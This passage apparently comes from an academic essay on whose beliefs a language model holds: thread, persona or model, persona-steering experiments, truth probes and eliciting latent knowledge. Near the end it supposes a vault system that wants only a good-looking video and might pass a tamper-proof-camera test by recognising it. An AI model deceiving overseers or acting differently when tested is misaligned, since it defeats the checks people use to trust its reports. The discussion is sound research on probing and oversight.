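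| Thread | The whole conversation, even if several models take turns | A new model has to rebuild its internal states from the transcript |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which the model keeps one character | It starts with access to the previous character's memories |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms that produce one character in any conversation | No memory connects its conversations |

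Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance and the two persona-based candidates are the strongest. Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting entity and calls the conversational character an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) dispute this view and defend the idea that characters can have minds.

An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a conversation's continuity depends on more than its transcript, because the internal states a model carries forward also affect who it takes itself to be. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored internal states for the model's own earlier words towards the assistant persona. Asked who it was ten times in each condition, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original states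 and a language model every time with the edited ones. The test is small, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary.

The claim that larger models have more consistent beliefs can be too easy to satisfy if the believer is defined too narrowly. If each conversation has its own believer, contradictions between conversations don't count, and even a small model may pass as consistent. In the extreme case, where each answer has its own believer, no believer could contradict itself. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by looking for entities that have coherent, fairly simple beliefs and don't divide the system too finely. Rising consistency across separate conversations is therefore most relevant to the beliefs of the model, or of a persona that spans conversations.

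Even a persona that spans conversations can hold contradictory beliefs. Two users might tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, and it could believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison seems right for news, but it is less convincing for Redpath's place of death if neither conversation contained any evidence about it.

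It is also unclear whose beliefs truth probes measure. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction for truth changed with the persona, so that the probe tracked what the current character treated as true. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that playing a historical figure left a model's representations of truth largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed them more broadly. Shallow role-play may not change what a model represents as true, while a deeper change of character may.

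In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin found that the main direction separating the assistant from other characters behaved almost identically during the user's text, whichever character the model played in its replies. They suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user at those points. Nobody has shown that truth directions work the same way, but if they do, a probe applied to a statement in the user's message might partly measure the model's representation of what the user believes.

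### Questions that people cannot check

Eliciting latent knowledge matters most for questions to which people don't know the answer, but those questions also provide the weakest evidence about which property a model's answers fit best. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled claims, which excludes Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of free will and string theory. Even if a model's answers converged perfectly on settled claims, they could fit truth, ease of checking online and acceptance by scientists equally well.

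In the example of the diamond in the vault, the model might represent whether the diamond is there, or it might represent what a careful viewer would conclude. Scale needn't favour the first interpretation, because a larger model should be better at predicting both where the diamond is and what the viewer would conclude.

Coherence is easier to test on such questions. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's credences in the two should sum to 1. But the careful viewer's conclusions are also coherent, because a good fake shows a consistent world in which the diamond is safe.

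Testing how the model uses a representation is more promising, but the same action can fit different combinations of beliefs and desires. When the vault system picks a plan whose predicted video looks good, an observer could say that it believes the diamond is gone and wants a good-looking video, or that it believes the diamond is safe and wants to keep it safe. Researchers could help distinguish these interpretations by offering to replace the camera with one that can't be tampered with. A system that wanted only a good-looking video would have a reason to refuse, while one that believed the diamond was safe and wanted to keep it safe would not. Researchers can design such tests only for interpretations they have thought of, and a system that wanted only a good-looking video could still accept the new camera if it recognised the test.

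It also matters here whether we attribute beliefs to the predictor or to the assistant. Christiano and colleagues wanted to find out what the predictor knows, which is a fact about the weights and the computation they carry out. Asking the assistant a question gets the assistant's answer, which may differ from what the predictor knows. If they differ, making the assistant's beliefs more consistent would make its reports easier to predict, but no closer to what the predictor knows.

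The model may also have no determinate belief on some questions. A question-answerer that always has to choose will still answer "Edinburgh" or "London", and its answer will look just like a report of knowledge. One precaution is to build several question-answerers that do equally well on checkable facts and withhold the answer when they disagree. Even if they agree, they might all be reporting what a careful viewer would believe rather than what the model believes.
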